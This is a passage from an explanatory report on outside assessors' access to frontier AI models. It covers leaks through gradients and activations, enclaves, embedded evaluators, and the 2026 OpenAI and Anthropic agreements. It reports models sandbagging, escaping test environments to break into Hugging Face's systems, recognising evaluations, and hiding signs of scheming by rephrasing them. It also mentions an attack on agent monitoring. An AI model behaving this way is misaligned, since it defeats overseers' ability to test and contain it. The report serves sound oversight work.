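An interface keeps the parameters on the developer's servers, which run the test and send back the result, but the result itself can leak them. The small scorer's gradient equals its weights, so an interface that returned a single gradient would give away all three parameters. If it returned only the signs (+, −, +), an assessor could still run the fast gradient sign method, but not DeepFool, which also needs the sizes. One gradient from a large network reveals much less, but an assessor may collect thousands.

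Activations can also reveal parameters. Suppose one layer computes 10,000 weighted sums of 10,000 inputs, and the interface returns both the inputs and the sums. After 10,000 sufficiently varied inputs, an outsider would have enough equations to solve for the layer's 100 million weights. To prevent this, the developer can run the assessor's probe on its own servers and return only the score. It can also limit how much data leaves those servers. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying two terabytes would take 2,000 days, but the limit would also slow down an honest assessor who needed many activations to train a new probe.

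In remote retraining, the assessor uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the assessor tests the copy. This is enough for the one-example check that exposed Cedar's sandbagging. The main danger is misuse, because the copy may no longer refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack. The developer can log every query and delete the copy after the test.

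In practice, interfaces have often given assessors less access than this. For a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists access to the final model, a version without safeguards and the model's raw written reasoning, but not to activations or gradients.

Outside testing also carries the risk that a model will reach systems outside the test. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests run by two outside partners. A developer therefore has to check that an assessor can both protect passwords and contain the model.

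### Enclaves and sealed rooms

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its data hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer loads the parameters and the assessor loads the test. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program so both sides can check that it is the one they approved, and the enclave releases only the agreed results. An enclave can protect the assessor too, because a developer who never sees the test questions cannot train on them. But an assessor who finds something unexpected has to get a new program approved before investigating it. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

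A zero-knowledge proof, another cryptographic tool, could show that a result came from a particular set of parameters without revealing them. This would help an assessor who asks the developer to run PGD and cannot otherwise check that the developer used the right model. These proofs are also slow for large models.

A sealed room relies on locks and supervision instead. Charnock, Williams and colleagues give examples from other fields. In US patent cases, experts read the opposing company's source code on that company's secured computers. They may not take copies away, and each inspection is logged. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank provides a lockable room with workstations and read-only access to its systems.

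An AI developer could offer the full model in the same way, but the contract would have to let the assessor change a copy, because read-only access would rule out retraining. A large model also needs far more processors than fit in an office, so the room would probably contain only terminals connected to the developer's machines, and the assessor would depend on the developer for computing time.

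### Working inside the company

Embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices, usually on its devices, and can question its staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that this can be safer than deep remote access, because the developer controls the devices and nothing sensitive has to cross the internet. Evaluators can also test systems that are hard to reproduce for outsiders, such as the software that monitors the developer's own AI agents.

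METR's first two on-site reviews give some idea of the time and money required. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's agent monitoring. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated an incident at OpenAI. During an internal test, OpenAI's models had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators planned two days on site and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000.

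Even on site, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. "Embedded" only describes where an assessor works, so the contract still has to list what they may test.

Developers also worry about legal costs. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer may fear that an incident report it shares with an assessor will end up in court the same way.

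### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms, and Transluce published its own terms.

| Assessor | Subject | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
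| Goodfire | problems that arise during training | the model's internals |
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | samples of checkpoints and of the model's work during that run, with monitoring records |
| Transluce | how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

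A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters from one point in training. "Access to checkpoints" can mean anything from querying the model to retraining it, so an assessor cannot tell from the phrase alone which tests they can run.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

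OpenAI also keeps a list of employees whom the assessors may talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This rule is most likely to deter an employee who wants to report something management has not disclosed.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review starting in early December. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

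OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

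### Anthropic's pledge and the White House Accord

Altman's promise followed one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic committed to giving an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work on these terms and would publish its results (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

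This is a stronger promise than OpenAI's pilots, mainly because it has no end date. But an employee's access depends on the job, and a risk assessor may not need the parameters. So a contract that promises "employee-like access" should name the job and list the tests that someone in that job can run.

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI, which also made commitments under the Accord, presents its November agreements with four assessors as fulfilling them. Those agreements give the assessors very different access, so a pledge to work with an auditor does not determine what the auditor may see.

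### When testing starts and what it produces

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is too late, because developers use models internally long before release. By then, a misaligned model could have set itself running without permission or tampered with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model alone can't check. The Hugging Face incident supports the argument for earlier testing, because it involved models that OpenAI was still testing internally.

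Apollo's third reason is that models may recognise tests, and can learn to do so during training. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 went from mentioning that it was being evaluated in 2% of cases to over 20% during one stage of training. They add that signs of scheming can appear during training and then disappear from view if the model stops writing them down or learns to phrase them innocently. An assessor with every parameter of the final version could miss signs that were visible in an earlier checkpoint.

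Apollo offers this kind of assessment, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The final version also still needs testing, because later training may add or remove faults and the public uses that version. But starting early need not be a large burden, because developers can provide checkpoints through the same kind of interface as released models, and assessors can test them while training continues.

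A contract that followed Apollo's argument would set a start date during training, name the checkpoints, include models that the company uses only internally, and let the assessor publish findings about those models. Transluce's agreement gives it access to at least one such model but forbids it to publish the results, so the public will not learn what Transluce finds at the stage that worries Apollo most.

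Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful once companies have given evaluators access. Access alone does not guarantee a sound assessment. The developers of the seven defences with masked gradients had full access to their own models and still overestimated how well the defences worked. METR and Redwood Research had so much material to analyse at OpenAI that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

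If access alone is not evidence of security, a contract has to specify the work as well as the permissions. It would state the property to test, the attacks to run, the computing budget and the skills of the team. It would also require the developer to keep the tested version available so a second assessor could repeat the tests. Otherwise, the developer could respond to a bad result by saying it has since changed the model, and nobody outside could check the original finding.

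### Who pays and who may publish

An assessor that depends on a developer for money has a reason to soften its findings. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic does pay its assessor, the consulting firm Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Few non-profits could match that, so a ban on developer payments could leave too few assessors unless someone else funds them.

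A contract can make an assessor's fee independent of the findings. One developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had paid some private consultants, but that payment did not depend on what they found. Such terms remove the most direct incentive to report favorable results, though a consultant who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. A pooled fund, with several developers paying in and someone else choosing the assessor, would weaken that remaining incentive.

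Judging by its task, Goodfire is the least independent of OpenAI's four assessors. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may still make the models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent assessment.

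The prospect of a job can compromise an assessor as easily as a fee can. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest similar limits on AI evaluators working for the developer they assessed or its competitors, which would also help protect trade secrets. But few people have the skills for this work, and such limits may deter some of them.

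Assessors have gained more control over publication, at least on paper. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. Under the November terms, Transluce has editorial control, and both Transluce and Apollo may say how redactions affected their conclusions. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a working attack, but the contract needs a deadline, or a slow repair could block publication indefinitely.

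Some contracts might include an exit clause, which lets a developer stop publication of the findings. Suppose ten reviews take place, four find serious faults, and developers block three of those four. The public sees seven reports, one of which describes serious faults, so the rate appears to be 14% instead of 40%. Charnock, Williams and colleagues say that a contract with such a clause could still require the parties to disclose that the review took place. Readers would then know that three reports were missing, though not why. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend a stronger rule, with detailed reports at least every three months and redactions only for sensitive information.

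### When a developer refuses access

Transluce can ask for more access during its review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose requiring the developer to grant each request unless it gives the assessor a specific reason not to. They also suggest that assessors could eventually take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body, but acknowledge that this might make developers less willing to volunteer.

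Government testers can face the same problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said its own testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Under the seven-step procedure, the institute's verdict would be "inconclusive" regardless of OpenAI's results. Under a voluntary agreement, an assessor can do little more than publish that verdict, whereas the European Commission can fine a provider that refuses it access to a general-purpose model.
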